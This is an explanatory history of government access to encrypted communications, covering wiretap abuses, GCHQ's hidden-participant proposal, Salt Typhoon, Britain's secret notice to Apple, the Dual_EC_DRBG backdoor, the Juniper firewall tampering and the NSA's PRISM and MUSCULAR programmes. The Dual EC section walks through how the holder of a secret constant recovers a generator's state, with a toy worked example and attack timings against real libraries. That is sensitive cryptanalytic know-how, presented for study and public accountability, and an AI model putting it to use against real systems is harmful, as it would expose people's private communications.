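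The authors had examples of built-in access going wrong, most of them from telephone networks, where governments do require companies to provide for wiretaps.

| System | What went wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Telecom Italia, 1996–2006 | Insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges, politicians and journalists |
| Vodafone Greece, 2004–2005 | Unknown people tapped 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months |
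| Cisco's design for internet wiretaps | An IBM researcher reported in 2010 that it was insecure, after several European carriers had put insecure versions into use |
| Telephone switches built for government wiretaps | The NSA found security problems in every switch it was given to test |
| Google's database of surveillance targets | Chinese agents broke in, presumably to learn which of their people were being watched |

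The paper calls the number of abuses "small but troubling" and does not compare it with the number of crimes that wiretaps helped to solve. None of the cases involved a store of encryption keys. The NSA's result is the strongest evidence because it does not depend on which scandals became public, and because the NSA found the problems even though it benefits from wiretaps.

Comey and Cameron had not described a system, so "Keys Under Doormats" had to rely on guesses about what one would look like. The paper asked anyone who wanted access to publish technical requirements that others could test.

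### GCHQ's extra participant

Two GCHQ officials responded to this kind of challenge in November 2018. Ian Levy, who had defended GCHQ's dual mission, and Crispin Robinson, its technical director for cryptanalysis, agreed that the debate lacked detail. *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018) proposed that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat or call.

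In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the participants' devices have the keys to decrypt messages, but the devices usually rely on the company to tell them who the participants are. If Ann, Ben and Carol are in a group, the company's server gives Ann's phone the public keys of Ben and Carol. Under the proposal, if there were a warrant, the server would also give Ann's phone a public key belonging to the police. Her phone would then encrypt her messages for the police as well as for Ben and Carol, and the app would not show that anyone had joined.

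This avoids several of the problems with escrow. There is no master key or database of everyone's keys to steal. The investigator sees only messages sent after joining. The company has to act separately against each target, which makes mass surveillance harder.

But users would have to rely on an app that could show them a false list of who was in a conversation. The software that hides the extra participant would be on every user's phone, and a dishonest employee or an intruder who controlled the company's server might be able to use it. Other governments could order the company to use it too, so the proposal does not solve the problem of jurisdiction. It would also rule out improvements that let users check the list of participants themselves, since these would expose the investigator.

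According to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Levy and Robinson argued that the details of such a system would probably become public, and that criminals would not simply move to other services when that happened. If they were right, governments have less reason to keep their demands secret than Britain later claimed.

### Salt Typhoon

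American carriers have long had to make court-ordered wiretaps possible. In late 2024 it emerged that a hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecommunications and internet companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and reached the systems they use for those wiretaps. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links the group to China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

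The 1997 and 2015 reports predicted this kind of attack. A wiretap system is valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it can show whom the police are watching, including the service's own agents. The idea of "nobody but us" fits such a system poorly, because any US advantage in computing power is useless once a rival gets into the system.

The Salt Typhoon hack is weaker evidence that wiretap systems made the break-ins possible, because the networks had plenty of other weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by the US cybersecurity agency, that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities". One was SS7, an old protocol that carriers use to connect calls. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used it for some early reconnaissance but not to get in. Without the wiretap systems,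 the hackers might still have entered the networks, but they would have found less.

The cybersecurity agency kept the warning from the public for four years and resisted pressure from Congress to publish it. Senator Ron Wyden says earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the intrusions. Nobody can know whether Congress would have acted, but the secrecy kept customers and legislators from pressing the carriers to improve.

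### Britain's orders to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Early in 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received one. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps the encryption keys to backups, photos and most other data on the user's devices. When the feature is off, Apple holds those keys in its data centres and can hand over the data when the law requires.

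In February 2025 Apple stopped letting new British users turn the feature on, and it challenged the government at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases. The company said it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. Withdrawing the feature let Apple avoid building one, but it left new British users without a protection against both the police and anyone who might break into Apple's data centres.

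The order would have covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. This drew objections from the American government. President Trump compared the demand to something "you hear about with China", and in August 2025 his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In September Britain issued another order, which people familiar with the reporting believe applies only to British users. British officials told the *Financial Times* that the American government was no longer pressing them to withdraw it.

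American pressure appears to have protected Apple's customers abroad, while new users in Britain still cannot use the feature. The 2015 report warned that governments would disagree over who should have access, but it mostly considered conflicts with countries such as China and Russia. This dispute was between close allies whose intelligence agencies work together.

The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The government refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed, arguing that confirmation would damage national security. On 19 November 2026 the three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected that argument and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. They inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind some of the newspaper reports, according to *UK secrecy over the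 Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Official confirmation would therefore give criminals and foreign spies almost no new information. The judges agreed that publishing the notice in full would cause harm, and did not decide which details might be released later.

Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general about the dispute but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. Sir Jeremy Fleming, a former director of GCHQ, had argued in 2025 that the agencies needed to be more open to keep their "license to operate".

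After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson also said that elected governments and judges should make such decisions, not the boards of technology companies. The principle is reasonable, but ministers would not admit that the order existed, so voters and Parliament could not debate it.

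The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple argues that the Act does not allow the government to regulate which security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November 2026, new users in Britain could not turn on Advanced Data Protection. Those who already had it would eventually have to switch it off to keep using their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a date.

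## Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard with a suspected backdoor

The government said openly that it would hold the Clipper chip's keys. The NSA also wrote a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, and whoever chose two of its published constants could have secretly kept a key to it. ISO, the international standards organisation, adopted the generator in 2005, and NIST followed in 2006. Classified documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had deliberately built in the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. By then, intruders had turned the same weakness to their own use in a widely used American firewall.

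### Why encryption needs random numbers

Encryption programs constantly need numbers that nobody can guess. Some become secret keys, and others, called nonces, are sent unencrypted and used for only one connection. A computer collects a little real randomness from events such as the timing of keystrokes, and a pseudorandom number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as the programs need. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. For each request, it calculates an output from the state, then replaces the state with a new one.

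These calculations are deterministic, so anyone who learns the state can work out every later output. Suppose a web server sends a visitor a nonce and then uses the next numbers from the same generator as a secret key. An eavesdropper who can work out the state from the nonce can also calculate the key. A 256-bit key is then no safer than a 40-bit one, however good the cipher is. The server's owner doesn't notice, because the numbers still look random.

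### Two points on a curve

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC for short, uses an elliptic curve, which is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by that prime. A rule for adding two points gives a third point on the curve, and 3P means P + P + P. On a curve of the size used in practice, a computer can quickly calculate sP even if s has 77 digits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find s from P and sP.

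The standard fixes two points, P and Q. In the usual version the state s is a 256-bit number, and the generator repeats two steps:

1. It calculates sQ, takes the x-coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the other 240.
2. It calculates sP, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the new state.

An outsider who sees the output cannot work back to s, but the method is slow. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) puts it at about a hundred times slower than the other generators in the same standard, even with every known optimisation.

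### From one output to the next state

Some number d links the two points, so that P = dQ. Finding d from P and Q would take an impossibly long calculation, but the person who makes the points can choose d first and calculate one point from the other. That person can then use a simple identity:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

The output reveals most of the x-coordinate of sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the next state.

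A tiny curve shows the whole attack. Take y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with P = (5, 1) and Q = (7, 11). Doubling Q gives P, so d is 2. Coordinates run from 0 to 16 and take five bits. This toy generator drops the first two bits and outputs the last three. Starting from state 3, it produces:

| Secret state s | x-coordinate of sQ | Output | Next state, from sP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 13 (01101) | 5 (101) | 10 |
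| 10 | 9 (01001) | 1 (001) | 7 |
| 7 | 16 (10000) | 0 (000) | |

An attacker who knows d sees the first output, 5. The full coordinate must be 5 or 13, because the other five-bit numbers ending in 101 are larger than 16. If it was 5, the point was (5, 1), which doubles to (6, 3), so the next state would be 6 and the next output 2. If it was 13, the point was (13, 7), which doubles to (10, 11), so the next state would be 10 and the next output 1. The generator's actual second output is 1, so the state is 10, and the attacker can predict that the third output will be 0.

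(Each x-coordinate belongs to two points, here (13, 7) and (13, 10). The attacker can use either, since doubling them gives the same x-coordinate.)

At full size, the 16 missing bits leave 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible coordinates. About half of them belong to points on the curve, so the attacker multiplies roughly 33,000 points by d and checks each result against the next output. A laptop can do this in seconds. Without d, the attacker has to solve the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography depends on.

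### How the generator became a standard

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) reconstructed in *Dual EC* how Dual_EC_DRBG became a standard, partly from NIST records released under freedom of information law. They are hostile to the NSA, but they print the emails and drafts they rely on.

By 2003 ISO had a draft standard for random number generators that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement, based on an unfinished American standard that included Dual EC. ISO developed the American text and published it two years later.

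NIST was preparing its own version of the same text. The published standard listed two NIST employees as its authors and did not mention the NSA. In 1991, NIST had similarly presented the Digital Signature Algorithm as its own proposal. According to the cr.yp.to blog, a lawsuit later revealed that the NSA had designed the algorithm.

One of the two listed authors, John Kelsey, did not feel able to judge Dual EC. In an internal draft he asked for help from "one of the NSA guys" with the right mathematical background, and next to his explanation of the generator's security he wrote, "I'm really blowing smoke here." In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, a contractor who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key could work out d.

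Johnson also mentioned a safer way to produce Q, which is to put an arbitrary phrase through a scrambling function and turn the result into a point. Others can repeat the calculation, and nobody learns how the point relates to P. "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it", he wrote. Kelsey said ten years later that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

In 2005 Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the possible backdoor to the American committee. By Kelsey's account, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices with those points to pass government certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST added an appendix explaining how to do so, but advised against it in the standard, and a product with its own points could not be certified. A company that wanted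 to sell Dual EC products to the government therefore had to use the NSA's points.

Outside experts had meanwhile found another flaw. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed in March 2006 that the output was slightly biased, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved his attack in May. Dropping more bits would have reduced the bias. It would also have closed the backdoor, because an attacker could not try every possible value of, say, 128 missing bits. NIST kept the limit at 16. Bernstein attributes the standard's argument for this limit to the NSA and says it relied on counting the wrong set of numbers. He says the corrected argument supports dropping more than half of the bits.

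A revision in March 2007 made the backdoor more useful. Some programs mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request. Under the 2006 rules, this could stop an attacker from working out the next state from the output. The revised version updates the state once more at the end of each request, so the attacker can recover that state and then only has to guess the extra data. NIST said the change was meant to protect the latest output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done this without helping an attacker. The revision may have mattered little in practice, since none of the attacks Checkoway and colleagues later carried out depended on it.

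### Warnings that most people ignored

Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, had found the backdoor by January 2005 and applied for patents on both using it, as a form of key escrow, and avoiding it. The Patent Office sent the application to the Defense Department, which could have asked for a secrecy order like those imposed on Davida and Nicolai in 1978. The department recommended against one in February 2006. This counts a little against a coordinated cover-up, though the officials who handled the application may have known nothing about the NSA's plans. The application appeared online in July 2006, a month after NIST's standard, and clearly described the attack, but hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013.

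Shumow and Ferguson gave the public warning in August 2007, in a short talk at a cryptography conference. *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* showed that a number linking the two points must exist and that whoever knew it could predict the output. Shumow and Ferguson noted that the standard did not explain how its authors had derived Q. They also said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor.

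In November, Schneier (2007) advised readers of *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* not to use the generator "under any circumstances". NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would have them, and it left the standard unchanged. Most cryptographers assumed nobody would choose such a slow generator. In a 2008 talk, Shumow himself called an exploit "possible but improbable", partly because the NSA would have run too great a risk of getting caught.

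### The leaked documents and the RSA contract

On 5 September 2013, *The New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw. The newspaper described a 2006 standard with a weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers had found, a description that fits only Dual EC. It also reported that the NSA had written the standard and pushed it on the international group, privately calling the effort "a challenge in finesse". NIST replied that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard", as quoted in *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived Wikipedia article.

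The reports also led people to check who was using the generator. NIST's own list showed it in dozens of commercial products. It was the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that RSA Security sold to other software makers. Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) notes that RSA warned developers against this default on 19 September, two weeks after the newspaper reports and six years after the warning from Shumow and Ferguson.

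That December, Menn (2013) reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. He cited two unnamed sources familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. Most of the dozen current and former RSA employees he interviewed thought the company had been wrong to agree, but several said that government officials had misled RSA by presenting the generator as an advance in security.

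iTnews' longer version of the story, *RSA paid $10m by NSA for encryption backdoor*, adds that RSA adopted Dual EC before NIST approved it. According to an official familiar with the process, the NSA then cited the algorithm's early use inside the government as a reason to approve it. Former employees said that business managers handled the deal and that the company's research group, which might have objected, was mostly gone by then.

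RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to add a "known flawed" generator, in a statement quoted by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. It also said it had never made a contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products", according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). In these statements RSA denied a motive but did not deny that the NSA paid it to change a default, and it could have taken the money in good faith. Art Coviello, its executive chairman, said in 2014 that RSA's remaining customers for encryption tools were mostly the federal government and firms selling to it, so the default helped RSA meet certification requirements.

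If Menn's sources are right, RSA probably would not have chosen Dual EC for its customers without the contract. The customers gained no security from that choice. The standard that contained Dual EC also offered three faster generators without that weakness. With DES, the NSA had at least helped to strengthen the tables while it shortened the key.

### What is known and what is inferred

| Claim | Evidence |
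| --- | --- |
| Whoever made P and Q could have kept the secret number d | Mathematics that anyone can check |
| The NSA supplied the generator and its points | Statements by Kelsey of NIST |
| The NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to make Q | Johnson's email of October 2004 |
| The NSA designed the weakness deliberately | Leaked memos, as described by *The New York Times* |
| The NSA paid RSA to make Dual EC the default | Two unnamed sources |
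| The NSA kept d and used it to read messages | Inference |

Nobody outside the agency can tell by studying the points whether the designer kept the private key used to make Q, because Q would look exactly the same if the designer had destroyed the key.

Dickie George, the NSA official who had recalled the search for DES, offered an innocent explanation at a conference in May 2014. He said he had told the standards group that the NSA wanted the generator in the standard for its own use, that nobody else would use anything so ugly and slow, and that others could choose their own points. This would explain why the NSA wanted certification for its existing devices, but not why it silenced Johnson or why it would pay RSA to give the generator to everyone else. The case for a deliberate backdoor is strong, though the evidence that the agency ever used it is much weaker.

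### Attacks on real products

George also challenged critics to generate their own curve points and show that they could recover the secret state in practice. Checkoway and colleagues had done so a month earlier. They tested four software libraries that implement TLS, the standard method for securing web connections. Since they did not know the NSA's d, they replaced Q in each library with their own point, then recorded connections and tried to decrypt them.

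The attack's difficulty depends on how much raw output a server reveals. The attack works best with 30 consecutive bytes, but many TLS servers reveal only 28, which raises the number of possible coordinates to try from 2¹⁶ to 2³².

| Library | Longest time to recover the state, on 16 processors |
| --- | --- |
| RSA BSAFE for C | about 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes |
| Windows SChannel | 63 minutes, or 3 hours from a single connection |
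| OpenSSL, after a repair | about a second to 83 minutes, or longer if the attacker knows less about the extra data |

RSA's C library was the easiest target because of how it stored and reused leftover output. The electricity for most of the attacks cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar. An eavesdropper could also record connections and decrypt them years later. With some types of signature, one broken connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, which would let the attacker impersonate the site.

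OpenSSL, which many web servers use, had a bug that shut down its Dual EC generator as soon as it started. The code had passed government certification anyway, and the researchers had to fix the bug before they could attack the generator. Probably nobody had ever used Dual EC in OpenSSL, unless a company had fixed the bug privately.

Few websites seem to have been at risk from the Java version of RSA's library. That version left a recognisable mark in its connections, and a scan of eight million servers found the mark on only 386. The scan could not count users of RSA's C library, or any use of the libraries outside websites.

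The researchers also found unused code in RSA's Java library for a proposed TLS feature called Extended Random, which makes each side reveal more random bytes. An NSA employee had co-written the proposal, and the Defense Department had asked for it and paid for the work. The stated reason was that the existing nonces were too short for high-security use. Bernstein and colleagues found no attack that longer nonces would prevent, but longer nonces would reduce the computation needed for the Dual EC attack by a factor of about 65,000. Checkoway and colleagues had no evidence that RSA ever shipped a version with the feature enabled.

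### Juniper's firewalls and the replaced Q

Juniper Networks added Dual EC to its NetScreen devices in October 2008. These combined a firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link between offices or employees. As precautions, Juniper used its own Q instead of the NSA's and passed the output through a second generator, which would hide the raw numbers that the attack requires.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues took apart dozens of versions of the software and found that the second precaution had never worked (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018). The program used a counter to track how much output the second generator still had to produce. A subroutine that ran first set the same counter to its final value, so the program skipped the second generator as if it had already finished and sent out the raw Dual EC numbers. The laboratory that certified the product missed the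 error.

The same release included other changes that helped an attacker. The device's nonces grew from 20 bytes to 32, which made them long enough for the attack, which needs at least 26. The software also began to prepare nonces in advance, usually before the secret keys for the same connections, so someone who recovered the generator's state from a nonce could calculate forward to the key. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. It is still unclear whether anyone knew the number linking P to Juniper's Q, because the company has never explained how it generated Q.

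In 2012 someone broke into Juniper's network and replaced Q in the source code. The intruder needed to change little else besides the value used to test Q. From then until December 2015, Juniper's official releases let whoever had made the new Q decrypt its customers' VPN traffic. The altered devices' output looked just as random as before, so no outside test could have revealed the change.

To check that this was practical, the researchers bought a NetScreen device and installed their own Q. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each from its own recorded traffic. In one of the three, the attacker also needs to know or guess a password.

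In October 2013, after the leaks, Juniper assured customers that its two precautions protected them. By then its devices contained the intruder's Q, and the second generator had been idle for five years. When the company announced the tampering in December 2015, it first restored the old Q. It agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

Bloomberg News' *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that Juniper added the generator because the Defense Department made Dual EC a condition for some future contracts. Its sources are a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees. Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor, and some objected, but the company wanted to keep a large customer. According to SecurityWeek, Juniper had confirmed to Congress that a customer asked for Dual EC, but did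 not name the customer. If Bloomberg's sources are right, this is a clear case of capture, because the engineers had better generators available and would have used one of them.

Two people involved in Juniper's investigation, and an internal document that Bloomberg saw, identified the intruders as APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. China rejects such accusations. No victim other than Juniper has come forward, and the company warned customers that they had no way to tell whether anyone had read their traffic.

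Juniper Networks (2020) wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that Dual EC had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. That may be true of the break-in, since the hackers did not need Dual EC to get into the company's network. But once inside, they could make a whole product line vulnerable to eavesdropping by changing one number. Without Dual EC in the software, they would have needed much larger changes, which a reviewer would have been more likely to notice.

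Dual EC looked like the ideal "nobody but us" weakness. It did not depend on the United States having faster computers, and nobody else could exploit it as long as d stayed secret. The intruders at Juniper got around this by replacing a constant in the algorithm with one whose d they knew, so they did not need to steal or calculate anyone else's. The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but later said it could not find the report.

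### NIST after Dual EC

NIST advised against using Dual EC in September 2013 and, according to conference slides by Checkoway and colleagues, removed it from the standard in April 2014. NIST told Bloomberg that it "no longer had full trust in the base assumptions" behind the generator's security.

Seven outside experts, including Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, then reviewed how NIST writes its cryptographic standards and reported in July 2014. They mainly advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's suggestions for itself and reject them when necessary. Kelsey's notes in the drafts show that NIST was far from able to do this in 2004. Reviewers also asked for "full documentation of all decisions", including what happened to each public comment. In 2016 NIST published a new account of its procedures that made openness and transparency formal principles,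 and it continued to consult the NSA.

The NSA had more trouble abroad with Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices that it published in June 2013, the month the Snowden disclosures began. It later asked ISO to standardise them. Delegates from several countries, including close allies such as Germany and Japan, suspected that the agency might know how to break the ciphers, and complained that it had explained too little about its design choices. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but ISO's encryption group rejected the rest in 2018. Nobody had found a practical attack on the full ciphers, and they may have been sound, but they lost support because delegates distrusted the NSA. Another ISO committee did adopt them for radio identification tags.

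NIST held an open competition for post-quantum cryptography. It published the rules in December 2016 and invited anyone to submit an algorithm with a full specification, working code and an analysis of possible attacks. The first round had 69 candidates, mostly from universities and companies in many countries. Over several rounds, researchers tried to break each other's designs in public, and NIST published reports explaining its choices. It selected four algorithms in July 2022, none of which came from the NSA, and issued the first three standards in August 2024.

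Public attacks removed some candidates that had looked strong. SIKE was still under consideration in the summer of 2022 when two researchers in Belgium broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Without a competition, researchers might have found a flaw like that only after companies had built the algorithm into their products.

Bernstein, who had entered several algorithms himself, sued in 2022 for records of NIST's dealings with the NSA, arguing that prompt disclosure would have exposed the problems with Dual EC much sooner. He also pointed out that almost all the candidates had lost security as public attacks improved. An agency with better attacks than the public, as the NSA had with differential cryptanalysis, could let a weak design win without bribing or persuading anyone.

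The NSA now tells operators of national security systems to adopt the new standards, which is some reassurance, since a weakness that China could also find would endanger American secrets. It would be less reassuring if the algorithms had room for a secret key, because the NSA could safely use a generator like Dual EC itself as long as it alone knew d. Kyber, the winning method for exchanging keys, has no obvious room for one. In place of a fixed point like Q, which a designer could have prepared in advance, it uses public values that each user generates from a fresh random seed.

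## The NSA as both defender and wiretapper of American technology firms

In January 2010 Google asked the NSA's defenders for help with a break-in that it had traced to China. In October 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that the agency's interceptors and GCHQ were, without telling Google, copying its users' data as it travelled between the company's own data centres. The NSA has helped American firms, including by warning them about flaws that it could have exploited. It has also driven away some of the firms' foreign customers and made their legal position in Europe less certain, and a flaw that it kept secret for years contributed to two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

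### Google asks for help

Google announced on 12 January 2010 that intruders had planted malicious code in its corporate network, stolen intellectual property, and at least tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The next day, according to a timeline by EPIC, the company began encrypting all Gmail connections by default. In early February, Reuters (2010), citing *The Washington Post*, reported that Google was finalising a deal for the NSA to help it investigate the attack.

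Critics objected at once. Consumer Watchdog's *Google asking spy agency for help* pointed out that the NSA had intercepted Americans' calls and emails without warrants after the September 2001 attacks. Landau thinks Google made the sensible choice. It had approached several federal agencies, and in her view only the NSA had the expertise to help a company after such an intrusion.

Outsiders cannot judge what Google got from the deal. EPIC requested records under freedom of information law, but the NSA replied that it "could neither confirm nor deny" having any information about its relations with Google (EPIC 2012). A federal appeals court accepted that answer in May 2012. The secrecy matters because the NSA's defenders have to learn how a company's network is laid out to investigate a break-in, and its interceptors would find that knowledge useful too. There is no public evidence that anything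 the NSA learned in 2010 helped it collect Google's data later, but Google's customers had no way to rule it out.

### PRISM and MUSCULAR

PRISM is the NSA's programme for obtaining data from American internet companies under legal orders. Congress authorised these orders in 2008, when it added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. An analyst chooses an email address or other identifier that appears to belong to a foreigner outside the United States. The company receives the identifier and must hand over the matching messages. If an American has written to that address, the agency gets those messages as well. A special court approves the rules for choosing targets, but not each target.

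The NSA and GCHQ ran MUSCULAR jointly, without any order or request to the companies. The fullest account is *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (Gellman and Soltani, 2013). Google and Yahoo had data centres on four continents and kept copies of users' data in several of them, so that a failure at one would not destroy anyone's mail. Each company's centres constantly exchanged updates over private fibre-optic cables, and Yahoo sometimes sent a user's whole email archive at once.

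When a Gmail user in Berlin opened her account in 2012, the connection from her browser to Google was encrypted because of a change Google had made after the Chinese break-in. But a server at the edge of Google's network removed that encryption, and her mail could then travel between data centres in readable form. An NSA slide includes a hand-drawn sketch of this server, with a smiley face and a note that encryption is "added and removed here!"

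The two agencies tapped the cables at points that remain secret. GCHQ fed everything into a temporary store that held three to five days of traffic. NSA software then unpacked the special formats the companies used internally, picked out what the agency wanted and discarded the rest. The discarded data included the output of the program that indexes web pages for Google Search. In one 30-day period, the operation sent 181,280,466 new records to NSA headquarters, or about six million a day.

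| | PRISM | MUSCULAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the data | The company, under a legal order | Cables between data centres, outside the United States |
| Company's knowledge | Received the orders but could not discuss them | None, by the companies' account |
| Legal basis | Section 702 | Executive Order 12333, a presidential order |
| Outside supervision | A special court | Little from Congress and none from the court |

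The NSA's search terms may explain the six million records a day, though Gellman and Soltani doubted it. According to one weekly report, the agency could contribute 100,000 search terms, more than twice as many as it used in PRISM. That works out to about 60 records a day for each term, which is plausible if a record can be as small as the sender and time of one email, and if whole mailboxes cross the cable at once. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many people the agency was watching.

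Collecting on this scale inside the United States would have been illegal. In 2011 the surveillance court had ruled against the NSA for using similar methods on American cables, on a much smaller scale. Abroad, the agency could presume that anyone using a foreign link was a foreigner. This presumption made more sense when each country had its own telephone network, but Google and Yahoo moved Americans' data around the world. The Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013) reported that the collected data almost certainly included American email.

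According to the briefing documents, the collection gave the agency important leads on hostile foreign governments. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those leads PRISM would have produced anyway.

### What the firms knew

The companies knew about the orders behind PRISM because they had to carry them out, although they said they had never heard the programme's name. In 2007 Yahoo had refused to comply with orders under an earlier law and fought them in the surveillance court. The government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost the case in 2008. The details stayed secret until 2014. The first stories about PRISM, in June 2013, suggested that the NSA could reach directly into the companies' servers. The companies denied this, and later disclosures mostly supported them, but secrecy rules kept the companies from explaining what they did hand over.

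MUSCULAR seems to have surprised Google and Yahoo. Google said it was "not aware of this activity", and Yahoo said it had not given any government access to its data centres. Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, who had announced the Chinese break-in nearly four years earlier, said the company was "outraged" (Democracy Now!, *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links*, 2013). But Google had already worried about such interception. In September 2013, well before the *Post* approached the company, its head of security engineering said it was racing to encrypt the links between its data centres, and called the contest with government agencies "an arms race".

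The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded to the *Post*'s story by saying that the agency had no access to Google's or Yahoo's servers and went through a court order. His answer addressed PRISM, not the cables the *Post* had reported on.

Yahoo complied with its orders because a court made it, and the companies had no choice about MUSCULAR, but they could still lose customers over both programmes. The deals over the weakened random number standard were different, because companies reportedly chose a bad algorithm to please a government customer.

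### Lost sales

In August 2013 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud companies would lose between $22 billion and $35 billion in sales over three years. The low figure assumed that foreign rivals would take 10% of the American companies' business abroad, and the high figure assumed 20%. He relied partly on an industry survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought the forecast was too low. He expected some American customers to hold back as well, and estimated that the loss could reach $180 billion.

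The industry boomed instead. Amazon's cloud business, the largest, grew from $3.1 billion in revenue in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google still held more than 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure.

Staten's number now looks far too high. Castro's is harder to judge because he was forecasting the loss of sales that American companies would otherwise have made, and a company can lose a tenth of its foreign customers even while its revenue quadruples.

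A few individual losses are easier to see. In December 2013 Brazil, whose president the NSA had spied on, chose the Swedish firm Saab over Boeing for a $4.5 billion order of fighter jets. A Brazilian official blamed the NSA affair for Boeing's defeat, though Saab's aircraft was also cheaper. The following June, the German government said it would end a contract with the telephone company Verizon, partly because of the revelations. Governments could act on their suspicions more easily than most customers, because they buy in large amounts and have reason to think the NSA is interested in them.

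### Changed searches

Ordinary users mostly stayed with Google, but some became more careful. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google's published figures on the popularity of 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after the first leaks in June 2013. They also had people rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the American government. In the United States, searches for the terms rated as risky fell by about two percentage points. The effect is small but fairly convincing, because the comparison with less risky terms rules out a general decline in searching as the cause.

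Jonathon Penney found a larger effect in *Chilling Effects* (2016), a study of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. He compared the trend in monthly visits before June 2013 with the trend afterwards, up to August 2014. Visits had been rising, but they dropped by between 20 and 30%, depending on the measure, and then continued to decline. But the news strongly affects how many people read about terrorism. Fighting in Gaza had inflated the earlier figures for the article on Hamas so much that Penney also ran the analysis without that article.

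Both studies found that people avoided certain subjects, which is different from leaving a company. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, roughly doubled its traffic in 2013 to over three million searches a day, but Google handled about a thousand times as many.

### The European court rulings

The longest-lasting damage was legal. European law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if the data will be adequately protected there. Since 2000, an agreement called Safe Harbour had let American companies meet this condition by promising to follow certain rules. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained in June 2013 that PRISM made those promises worthless, and used Facebook as his example.

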